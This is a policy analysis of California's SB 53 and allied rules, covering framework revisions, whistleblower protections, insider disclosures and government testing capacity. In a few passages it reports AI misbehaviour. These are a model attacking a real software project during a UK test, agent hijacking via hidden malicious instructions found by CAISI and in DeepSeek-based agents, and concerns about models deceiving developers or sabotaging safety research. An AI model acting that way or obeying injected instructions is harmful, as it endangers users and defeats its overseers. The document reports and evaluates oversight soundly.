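Anyone can read the documents that SB 53 makes companies publish, so outsiders can judge this part of the law better than its confidential incident reports. But the largest developers were already publishing such documents before the law required it. Twelve companies issued safety frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Describing the tests of a new model in a "model card" or "system card" had also become common practice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers had voluntarily made publishing frameworks an "industry best practice", in a finding reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of safety rules and cases. Judging what the duty added therefore requires comparing what companies published before and after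 it began.

### What companies changed

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, one commitment at a time. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, what triggered it or how firmly it bound the company. Claude models helped to classify 710 commitments, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. No second person checked the results, so small differences between companies mean little. These are Zhu's counts for revisions published shortly before SB 53 took effect or since:

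| Revision | Commitments weakened, removed or moved to another document | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 (early 2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft, first version to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |

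xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published little about its precautions and was the only one of the seven that never explained its revisions. On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, it issued a new framework and declared that it complied with the act. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the company adopted SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Its August version had used a threshold of 100 deaths. Otherwise little was new, and 39 of the 43 commitments that Zhu traced from August stayed materially the same.

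xAI had already introduced numerical limits for releasing a model, and its December framework sets two. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must lie less than half the time when a test pressures it to be dishonest. Many other promises are optional. xAI "may" publish its test results, and it "may" notify law enforcement of an imminent threat if it thinks this is warranted. SB 53 requires such notification for the most urgent critical safety incidents.

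Meta added the most, with a new framework that covers loss of control over AI systems as well as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, though it doesn't disclose which test scores would count as dangerous for those weapons. Anthropic kept its main framework and published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, in which it promised to list and justify material updates within 30 days. It has since withdrawn the first three versions of the compliance framework, so readers can't check the published list of changes. OpenAI's main framework was still the April 2025 version five months after SB 53 took effect, though the company published a separate governance framework around that time.

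Microsoft's revision shows how a legal minimum can replace a stricter voluntary promise. The company had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying it was aligning its schedule "with regulatory obligations". Twelve months is the longest interval the EU's Code of Practice allows between assessments of a framework. Microsoft's commitment was minor, but critics of modest rules fear that larger ones will be weakened in the same way.

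SB 53 can't take all the credit or blame for these revisions, because companies were also preparing for European rules and watching their competitors.

Large gaps remain in what companies publish about their models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale technological risks, found no human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause harm, for any of the flagship models it reviewed. Almost no company had obtained an independent review of its own safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing related to internal use, saying that testers had finished only "after some period of broad internal use". Outsiders therefore know little about the period when a company's staff are using its strongest model before its public release. *What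 Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends that companies describe such a model's capabilities, how staff use it, its safeguards and who is in charge of them.

### Promises to pause

Published frameworks have been most useful when outsiders compared several of them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to stop if their models became too dangerous.

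Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's security measures. In version 3.0, it promised to delay development only in narrower circumstances, such as when it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match its model. OpenAI had already reserved the right in April 2025 to relax its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without them. Meta had said it would not release a model rated "high" risk, but it now allows release if its precautions reduce the risk to moderate. The institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks.

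Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each announced these changes. The comparison showed that the leading companies had moved in the same direction and that some had made their caution depend on what their competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had built a lasting replacement. When KQED covered the Hugging Face attack later that month, it cited the institute's finding as context.

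Some companies have promised to stop only when they are safely ahead, which means the public should not rely on them to stop alone. Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-funded competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. Legislators can use these positions as evidence that effective restraint would have to bind competitors jointly.

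SB 53 deserves only part of the credit, because OpenAI made its change before the law existed and all four companies had published frameworks voluntarily. The law's main contribution is to stop large developers from withdrawing their frameworks when comparisons embarrass them.

### What companies leave out when they announce changes

SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification. Zhu tested how much readers could learn from the changelogs, blog posts and other explanations that companies issued for eight revisions. The companies clearly identified 36 percent of 392 material changes, mentioned the general subject of another 34 percent without making clear what had changed, and left out the remaining 30 percent. For version 3.0 of its framework, for example, Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its promise to pause,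 but did not mention dropping a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Companies did not clearly identify 70 percent of the commitments they weakened, compared with 52 percent of those they strengthened. The gap nearly disappears if vague mentions count as announcements, because companies left out 33 percent of the weakened commitments and 30 percent of the strengthened ones entirely. They seem to describe weakened commitments less precisely, but omit them only slightly more often. This may not be concealment, since the people who write a changelog may simply be more eager to describe what they have added.

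The law has not visibly improved these explanations. Companies failed to clearly identify 60 percent of changes in three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect, and 67 percent in five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the explanations got worse. Zhu argues that the law requires the wrong thing, because a justification explains why a framework changed without listing what changed. Publishing a marked-up copy would solve most of the problem with almost no effort. Anthropic does this for most revisions, but did not for version 3.0, the largest revision Zhu traced.

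### Grades and national comparisons

For the *AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence published by 3 June 2026 and answers to a survey, which five companies completed. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 (out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
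|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | D- | D |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | D- |

Only Meta's overall grade rose after SB 53 took effect. This is weak evidence of the law's effect, because the grades also cover matters such as military contracts and harm to users, and the institute added two indicators between the editions. The grades for safety frameworks are more relevant. The five companies with published frameworks scored between B- and D, and the institute concluded that the documents had "weak teeth". Thresholds often could not be measured, independent audits were rare, and it was often unclear who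 could stop a release. For instance, OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

The index's experts received an evidence sheet on frameworks that listed xAI's August 2025 text, although xAI had replaced it in December. The two versions were so similar that this probably made little difference to the grade. The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are true, because it cannot verify them.

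The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose 2024 scores supported the case for SB 53, provides a baseline from just before the law took effect. CalMatters reported that companies' average scores had fallen over the previous year and that only 3 of 13 companies regularly reported incidents. This decline in voluntary openness strengthens the case for making publication compulsory. Scores based on 2026 disclosures would help show whether the law has reversed the decline.

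Companies can also report on their safety practices under the G7's Hiroshima process, and the OECD collects the reports. In September 2025 the OECD published a synthesis of them, which according to the Future of Life Institute was one of the first comparisons of how AI companies govern themselves and manage risk. A common reporting scheme makes companies easier to compare than frameworks they design themselves. But participation is voluntary, and the institute's indicator records whether a company submitted a report, which is a poor guide to how informative the report was.

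*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the China-based World Internet Conference, rates governments instead of companies. Its researchers used public information to assess 24 countries on 22 indicators. They found that 10 countries had reasonably stable arrangements for disclosure and transparency reporting, but only 6 had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Governments have apparently found it easier to get companies to describe their precautions than to admit failures. The ratings cover which arrangements exist but don't measure whether anyone has learned from them. They are also not fully independent of the *AI Safety Index*, because the computer scientist Yi Zeng co-led the study and sits on the index's panel.

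### Did OpenAI break its own plan?

A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was an early test of SB 53's publication rules. OpenAI released this programming model in February 2026 and classified it as "high" risk for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its framework and therefore the law. The group read the framework as requiring safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

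OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the extra safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with an ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had set out this interpretation in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It had no definitive test for this ability, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, who concluded that the model lacked it. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

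The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Six months later, at the August hearing on the Hugging Face attack, Bauer-Kahan still found it "unclear" whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

The watchdog found the apparent conflict within days of the release by comparing two public documents. Before SB 53, OpenAI could have treated the complaint as a matter of reputation, but now it faced possible fines. The dispute also exposed a weakness in holding companies to their own safety rules. If a company can clarify a rule in the same report that announces a release, it can fit the rule to the model. It would be safer to make companies settle what a rule means before they know which product it will delay.

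### What can an outsider check?

Bauer-Kahan's remark does not apply to all of the law's duties. Anyone can check whether a company has posted a framework, whether the framework covers the subjects SB 53 lists, and whether a new model came with a transparency report. Anyone who kept the previous version of a framework can also check whether the company changed it and justified the change.

xAI may have failed that last check. In June 2026 it dropped its numerical limit on lying and promised instead to judge whether each risk was acceptable. Zhu could find no published explanation for this or for any of the revision's other 43 material changes. SB 53 does not define a "material modification", so xAI might argue that it owed no justification. That argument would be hard to make for a revision that removed one of the framework's two numerical limits.

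Bauer-Kahan was right about the confidential duties, because only Cal OES knows which companies have sent it incident reports or summaries of risks from internal use.

It is hardest to tell whether companies do what their documents describe. OpenAI reported testing GPT-5.3-Codex for autonomy, but readers cannot see whether the tests were thorough or what the full results were. Cal OES would not know either, because companies do not have to send it the underlying records. Because no audit is required, the attorney general would have to investigate to find out. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the report California based the law on, told CalMatters that the law's effect would depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and their resources.

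### Routine paperwork or a useful record?

*California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the libertarian Reason Foundation, praises SB 53's restraint but warns that reporting could become "a mere administrative formality". Large developers must summarise their internal risk assessments every quarter even if nothing has changed, and important information could get lost among routine filings. If that happened, the commentary predicts, legislators would turn to heavier regulation.

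A company can disclose very little even when the law requires it to publish something. Another California law, Assembly Bill 2013, also took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to describe their training data. In a response attached to its safety framework, xAI reported that it had trained its models on "trillions to tens of trillions" of tokens, the small units of text that models process, and that its sources included public internet data, purchased data and user data. That description would fit many large language models, so a regulator could learn almost nothing from it.

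A safety framework can be more useful than such a form because it contains promises that outsiders can compare with the next version and with the company's conduct. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework online without changing the version number. The new text applied only to models that surpassed the most advanced ones available, and no longer to those that matched them. No law then required Meta to explain the change. A large developer that did the same today would probably have to justify it, and if it didn't, researchers who had archived the old version could expose the change.

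This works only if the promises are specific. An outsider could test whether a model lies more than half the time under pressure, but nobody can verify that a company has judged a risk acceptable with a suitable margin. By making frameworks enforceable, SB 53 also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, which are much harder to break. xAI's June revision is consistent with that incentive.

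So far there is no sign that companies in general are rushing to make their frameworks vaguer. Google DeepMind removed a numerical example from one of its thresholds before SB 53 took effect, so companies were already becoming less specific without an incentive from the law. In Zhu's sample, 78 percent of the material changes made to existing commitments before 2026 weakened, removed or relocated them, compared with 72 percent of those made afterwards. A legislature could counter the incentive to be vague by requiring each framework to state at least some measurable thresholds and the tests that would show whether a model had crossed them. Companies would still choose the numbers, but readers could see which companies had chosen limits as loose as xAI's.

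## What have whistleblower channels brought out?

Employees can see things outsiders can't, such as whether a company tests its models as thoroughly as it promised in its published framework and whether anyone acts on a warning. Since 2024, staff at AI companies have told the public a good deal about both, mostly through journalists, open letters and resignation posts. No publicly known disclosure came through a channel that an AI law created.

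### The problem in 2024

OpenAI used to make departing employees choose between their shares and their freedom to criticise the company. William Saunders, a safety researcher who resigned in February 2024, described the terms at a Senate hearing that September. According to San Francisco Public Press, staff who refused to sign an exit agreement lost all their equity, and those who signed could not tell anyone they had. Whistleblower Network News reports that the news site Vox had published the agreements in May.

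OpenAI then dropped the terms from future contracts and released most former employees from them. According to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, Anthropic removed similar terms and promised not to enforce old ones against employees who raised safety concerns. Press coverage brought about these changes more than a year before California passed a law.

Employees also feared losing their jobs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired that spring, said the company told him it fired him rather than warning him because of a memo he wrote about security. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, considered this retaliation if his account was true. The open letter on a right to warn followed in June. Its signatories wanted to be able to raise concerns publicly and inside their companies without fear of retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers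 flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024).

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements violated federal whistleblower protections. Whether the SEC acted on the complaint is not publicly known. The complaint prompted senators to write to OpenAI about its employee agreements. In the same letter, they asked whether the company would keep its promise to use 20 percent of its computing resources for safety research (Senator Schatz's office, 2024).

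### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the text in AGORA, a company may not punish them for reporting that it has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe this, even if they turn out to be wrong.

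Covered employees may take these concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. A company may not use a contract to stop them. The act does not protect them if they go to the press, and the Institute for Law & AI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

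Other employees have narrower protection under California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking to the government or to a superior. SB 53 made this older law more useful by turning companies' safety promises into legal duties. Former OpenAI employees alleged in 2024 that the company had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures. At the time, breaking such a procedure was mainly an internal matter. A large developer that ignores a procedure in its published framework now breaks the law, and any of its employees can report the violation.

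Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. This should make it harder for a manager to bury a warning. But the Institute for Law & AI thinks companies could often work out who wrote a report, especially if few people are allowed to use the channel, and the act does not explicitly forbid them to try.

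An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the protected report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order temporary relief, such as stopping a dismissal, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from reporting. The state penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, so a large developer has much more to fear from the employee's lawsuit.

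### Did California protect too few people?

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. San Francisco Public Press found that legislators narrowed this group between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the final votes. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and companies rely on them for safety evaluations. The Signals Network, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers and had backed an early draft, called the change "concerning".

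Critics also object that SB 53 protects warnings about a danger only if it exceeds the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, another early supporter, said an employee would need a "crystal ball". New York's general whistleblower law covers warnings about a significant danger to a single person, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

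Some of the criticism of SB 53 goes too far. The act protects covered employees who reasonably fear a catastrophe, even before anyone is hurt, and it protects employees who report a harmless breach of the act. San Francisco Public Press reports that the act does not protect warnings made before harm occurs, except for predictions of catastrophe. It treats the four kinds of critical safety incident as the list of protected concerns, but the act uses that list only to define who counts as a covered employee. The early draft was also stricter in one respect, since it set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53*.

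Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower group as a compromise. He told San Francisco Public Press that if too many people were protected, more of them might use the protection unfairly against companies, which also had trade secrets to protect. Senator Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late amendments. He called the law "a very bold new step" because it protected reports of unsafe practices that broke no law. Federal laws for aviation, cars and railways already protected such reports, and they covered contractors too.

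SB 53 protects reports to officials and superiors, not leaks to newspapers, and California has exempted employees' reports from its public-records law. A contractor who tests models for dangerous abilities could therefore tell the attorney general about a problem with no more risk to trade secrets than an employee would, which weakens Gandhi's argument. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* criticizes the whistleblower provisions from the other direction, arguing that they have "serious side-effects" and that California already had significant general protections.

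### Europe and Congress

In November 2025 the European Commission launched an online tool for confidentially reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act to the AI Office, but the EU's Whistleblower Directive did not protect people who reported such breaches until 2 August 2026. An insider who used the tool in May 2026 to report OpenAI's takeover of the German wiki would have had only whatever protection other EU rules offered.

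The directive is broader than SB 53. It covers contractors and former workers, and it protects some people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. It also covers family members, which the Institute for Law & AI considers important in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI. But the directive takes effect through the national laws of EU member states, and those laws probably would not stop a San Francisco company from firing an employee in California.

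A federal bill would fill some of the gaps in California's law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law or substantial dangers to public safety, and it would let them report to Congress. Unlike California's law, it has no threshold of 50 casualties. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse if it is not enacted before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

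### What insiders have revealed

The most useful disclosure for regulators is that, in the months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. The New York Times reported the exchange, and 20 House Democrats cited it in a letter to OpenAI, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The lawmakers noted that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

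The employees had raised the weak monitoring with people who could have fixed it, and SB 53 protects employees who do that. Nobody has said whether they used the anonymous internal channel. If one of them had gone to the attorney general instead, California might have known about the problem before the attack, even though the company had no incident to report.

Other insiders have mostly offered warnings or opinions. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. The posts contained little that a regulator could investigate. *Anthropic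 insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reports that they still helped bring three senators with very different views on AI behind the same legislation. The speaker of the New York City Council then asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on AI bills.

Many concerns fall outside the new laws. In February 2026 an OpenAI researcher quit over the risk that advertising in ChatGPT would manipulate users, and explained why in the New York Times. The same week, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who opposed its plans for AI erotica. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, OpenAI said the executive had discriminated against a male colleague, and the executive called the allegation "absolutely false". Neither the concern about advertising nor the one about erotica involves a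 catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

| When | What insiders made known | Route |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements | Press |
| June 2024 | Fear of retaliation for raising safety concerns | Open letter |
| July 2024 | Claim that OpenAI's agreements broke federal whistleblower rules | Complaint to the SEC, then press |
| August 2024 | A "chilling effect" on publishing risk research at OpenAI | Press |
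| September 2024 | How OpenAI used equity to enforce its exit agreements | Senate testimony |
| February 2026 | Disputes at OpenAI over advertising and erotica | Press |
| 2026 | Warnings to OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring | Internal, then press |
| September 2026 | Coxon's warning about a race to superintelligence | Resignation posts |
| October 2026 | Call by OpenAI's David Robinson for AI labs to run like nuclear plants | Resignation and magazine essay |
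| October 2026 | Three researchers' account of why OpenAI fired them | Open letter |

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the August 2024 remark in an interview with Fortune (2024). *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. Some employees have also used open letters to ask for a policy, as in the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development. The SEC complaint and the Senate testimony did use official routes, but both existed long before SB 53.

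### Talking to outside evaluators

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October 2026 may discourage employees from speaking at all. The company said that Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had violated its policies on sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that talking to METR was his job.

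OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators. The researchers deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), points out that two days before the firings, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that committed companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

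Outsiders can't tell which account is right. But even if the researchers' version is true, SB 53 might not have protected those conversations, because outside evaluators are not on its list of recipients. The researchers would have a stronger claim if they could show that OpenAI had punished them for raising a protected concern with a superior. The gap matters because outside investigators revealed so much about the Hugging Face attack. A legislature could close it by protecting employees who give safety information to an evaluator their company has appointed.

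### Why the reports are hard to count

Insiders may have used the new channels without the public knowing. California keeps employees' reports confidential, and only the company sees reports made through its internal channel. Successful reports are also less likely to become public than failed ones, because an employee who gets a problem fixed quietly has little reason to call a journalist.

An employee's report can also contribute to a case without anyone saying so. California Attorney General Bonta, whose office receives covered employees' reports, sued OpenAI on 15 November 2026. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, which resembles what the two employees reportedly told executives. Nobody has said publicly whether an insider helped with the case.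 The office could have learned about the problem in other ways, from earlier press reports of the employees' warnings or through the subpoena Bonta served on OpenAI in September.

A low number of reports would be hard to interpret too. Employees might have nothing to report, or they might be afraid, unsure whether the law covers them, or doubtful that reporting would achieve anything. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of law.

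The attorney general's yearly summaries of reports from covered employees start in January 2027. The act does not require the summaries to count reports from other employees, reports to federal authorities, or reports that stay inside companies. Like Cal OES's incident summaries, they may contain little more than a count.

Legislators could learn more by comparing the attorney general's count of employee reports with Cal OES's count of incidents. Suppose four employees told the attorney general that their companies had failed to report an incident, while Cal OES had received no reports. Either the companies were hiding incidents, or they and their staff disagreed about what the law required, and legislators would have reason to find out which. If both counts were zero, legislators would learn very little. The attorney general could make the summary more useful by separating warnings of danger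 from allegations of lawbreaking, and by stating how many reports concerned events the office did not already know about.

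## Have the rules made governments more expert?

Incident reports and employee tips are of little use to officials who don't understand them. When Governor Newsom signed SB 53, he said it would strengthen California's ability to "monitor, evaluate and respond to" critical safety incidents, according to GovTech. The new laws have since brought a few specialists into government, but most of what officials are publicly known to have learned about frontier models came from testing them, usually with the developer's permission.

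### How to measure expertise

Staff and budget limit how much work a public body can do, and its legal powers and access to models determine what it can examine. Its published analysis shows whether it has learned anything. Its ability to challenge a company's account is the hardest to measure. It can do this by noticing what a report leaves out and getting an answer, or by running its own test and finding something the company missed.

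The World Internet Conference's comparison of 24 countries found that most had made more progress in building institutions than in technical evaluation and verification. A government can create an AI office much faster than its staff can learn to test a model, so the number of new offices is a poor measure of government expertise.

### California

The governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 would give Cal OES two positions and $618,000 a year to carry out SB 53. The agency would have 1,914 positions in total. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) shows that the same proposal included three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan pet rescues during evacuations. The state Department of Justice, run by the attorney general, would get eight positions and $2.2 million for SB 53 in the first year. The final amounts may differ.

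Legislators also passed SB 53 without an estimate of its cost to Cal OES. The administration told the committee that late amendments had kept the agency's costs out of the earlier analysis. The budget funds a way to receive incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks, but doesn't mention analysing them.

The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of Cal OES that helps defend public and private networks, runs the reporting portal. Its staff were well placed to understand the break-ins of 2026, but they are less obviously qualified to judge whether a model's deception of its developer has materially increased a catastrophic risk.

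Cal OES gained an AI specialist in June 2026, when the California Council on Science and Technology placed Michael Chen there as an AI science adviser (Friedrich, 2026, *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety*). Chen had worked at METR, the non-profit evaluator, where he advised leading developers on their safety frameworks and helped review one developer's report on the risk of sabotage by AI agents. His work at Cal OES covers critical safety incidents and the risks of internal use. A second adviser, Justin Norman, joined the Department of Technology, which must advise the legislature each year on SB 53's definitions.

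Chen arrived about five months after SB 53 took effect and weeks before the Hugging Face attack. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the cybersecurity center was still setting up procedures for responding to reports of extreme AI incidents, according to the transcript in CalMatters.

On the day of the hearing, Newsom announced an AI cyber defence programme at the same center and an AI cybersecurity officer for every state agency. SC Media's *California launches AI cybersecurity initiative amid growing threats* (2026) says the programme will use AI to find vulnerabilities, strengthen networks and respond to incidents. The new staff may help Cal OES understand what models can do, but their main job will be protecting networks, not checking what developers report.

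### New York

New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) has stronger powers than Cal OES but had barely begun hiring by the autumn. Marc Gilman joined as deputy director in September, a little over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer who was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. That background suits an office that must register companies and write rules, but it will also need people who can assess a model.

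The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, whose 2017 cybersecurity regulation requires banks and insurers to report certain incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline AI developers will face. Its staff should therefore know how to follow up on late or evasive reports, even if they have never tested a language model.

DIGIT opened registration for large developers in November. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Attorney General Letitia James created the enforcement unit that same month. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026) describes the unit's wider job as protecting residents' safety and privacy from AI's potential harms.

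States could make up for small teams by pooling the reports they receive. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) argues that New York could send confidential reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. An expert in one state could then notice a pattern that another state's staff had missed. But more officials would hold sensitive reports, which would increase the risk of a leak.

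### The EU AI Office

Of the bodies that receive mandated reports, the EU AI Office has the most specialists. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). New York Times reporting from late September, cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), put the office's AI safety unit at about 40.

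Since August the office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request access to them. It began using the power to demand documents on 24 August, when it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and interprets the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

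Critics think the unit is too small. Eight think tanks asked the Commission to increase the enforcement staff from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item. Until then, AI Founders expects the office to mostly respond to complaints instead of checking companies systematically. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said after the summer's hacking incidents that enforcement was not at the level he would like. The New York Times found that budget limits had slowed enforcement and that the office was still building the technical knowledge it needed.

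### Governments that test models

The UK AI Security Institute is the clearest example of a government learning about frontier models without a reporting law. It grew out of a taskforce that Britain gave £100 million in 2023. It has more than 100 technical staff, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) draws on tests of more than 30 models. The institute can't compel a company to hand over a model, so it relies on agreements with developers.

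California's legislators have relied partly on British officials for an independent view of a model made in California. At the August committee hearing, Anthropic's Kyla Guru cited the institute's published evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, alongside the company's own tests, to explain how Anthropic knew before release that the model was unusually good at hacking.

Testers can also rerun an event to find out what caused it. In July, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one of the institute's tests, and the institute then replayed the scenario with changes. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often said such an attack would be harmful when asked separately. SB 53's form would only have required a company to describe the original attack.

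The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, for which Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024. That August, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before and after release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that CAISI used this access to find two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which it combined with a method for hijacking AI agents. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

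In this case government staff knew about a product flaw that the maker had missed. A reporting duty could not have revealed it, because companies can only report flaws they know about.

CAISI has also tested models without asking permission, since anyone can download and run an open-weight model. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of several models from China's DeepSeek. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The White House also wants CAISI involved in sharing threat information. Its AI Action Plan calls for a center that would pass AI-related threat intelligence between critical industries, according to Mintz (2026).

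| | Cal OES | New York's DIGIT | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Two proposed positions and one science adviser | First full-time hire, a lawyer, in September 2026 | 36 to 40 in the safety unit | More than 100 | No current figure known |
| Budget | $618,000 a year proposed | Fees from large developers | No separate figure known | £100 million for its predecessor in 2023 | Up to $10 million in 2024 |
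| Legal powers | Receives reports | Makes rules and enforces them | Demands documents, evaluates models, fines | None over developers | None to compel access |
| Access to models | None required | None required | Can request it | Voluntary | Voluntary, plus open-weight models |
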